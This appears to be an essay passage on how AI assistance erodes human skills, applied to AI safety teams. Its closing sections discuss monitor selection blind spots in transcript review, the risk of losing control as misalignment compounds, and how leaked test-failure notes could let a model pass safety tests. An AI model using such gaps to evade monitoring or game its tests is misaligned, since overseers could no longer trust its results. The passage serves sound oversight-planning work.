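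Most of the evidence on skill loss comes from short experiments, many of them with students. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several. Shen and Tamkin found that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with an AI assistant scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz than those without one, and did not finish significantly faster. In another set of trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved people's immediate results but led them to do worse afterwards without it, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

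In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI help scored 0.89 out of 1 on coding tasks, and 26 without it scored 0.69. Immediately afterwards, 48 percent of the AI group accurately recalled a line of the code, compared with 85 percent of the other group. In a later test, 41 percent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the other group.

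AI help does not always have this effect. In a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, also in the review, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains were mostly among people who had asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

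The best evidence over several years on AI use and skill comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The paper suggests that qualifying for such contests selects people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. A safety team could apply this idea when hiring by asking candidates to interpret some test results without AI.

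The outage results from customer support can be reconciled with these studies because support staff remained responsible for every reply and saw within minutes how the customer reacted. An engineer who gives an agent a whole task sees much less of how it gets solved. Work that Claude "leads" is closer to the engineer's case, so the support study is probably too hopeful a guide to AI labs in 2026.

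None of these studies measures what happens to experts who supervise agents for years. A surgeon back from deployment can recover a faded skill within months, but juniors who never acquired a skill would have to learn it for the first time.

As a simple precaution, juniors could write down their own reading of a transcript before they see the agent's. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports this indirectly. In its logic-puzzle experiment, people asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. The paper suggests that tools should encourage a first attempt and offer partial hints. But the assistant was simulated, and those who asked for more help may have been the people who found the puzzles hard.

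### When the model's reliability is in question

Customers soon complain when a support assistant gives bad advice. A safety team has a particular problem if it depends on a model to remember and explain its past findings, because the team is studying whether similar models are reliable.

The risk of relying on an agent's answer depends on whether somebody can check it. If the answer is that a time limit spoiled last spring's test, and it cites the log, a successor can read the log. If the answer is that an odd transcript is harmless because the old team used to dismiss such cases, the successor needs the departed expert's judgement to know whether that is right. Agents are therefore safer for finding records and people than for replacing experts on ambiguous results.

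Human reviewers at Anthropic already see only a small part of the monitoring evidence. According to IT之家, an automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers. A person who read all 50 every week would get a lot of practice, seeing about 2,600 cases a year. But the system selects every case, so if it misses some kind of misbehaviour, the reviewers get no practice in recognizing it. Reading a small random sample of transcripts as well would help.

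Anthropic has warned that rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted in The Decoder). This would be more likely if fewer people had the judgement to understand such cases.

When a team records how its safety tests fail so that agents can use the information, those notes can also help a model pass the tests. If they end up in the training data or working files of a model under test, the results may be worthless. The team has to keep its most useful notes away from the models it tests, and perhaps from any agent built on them, so people still have to know what is in those notes.
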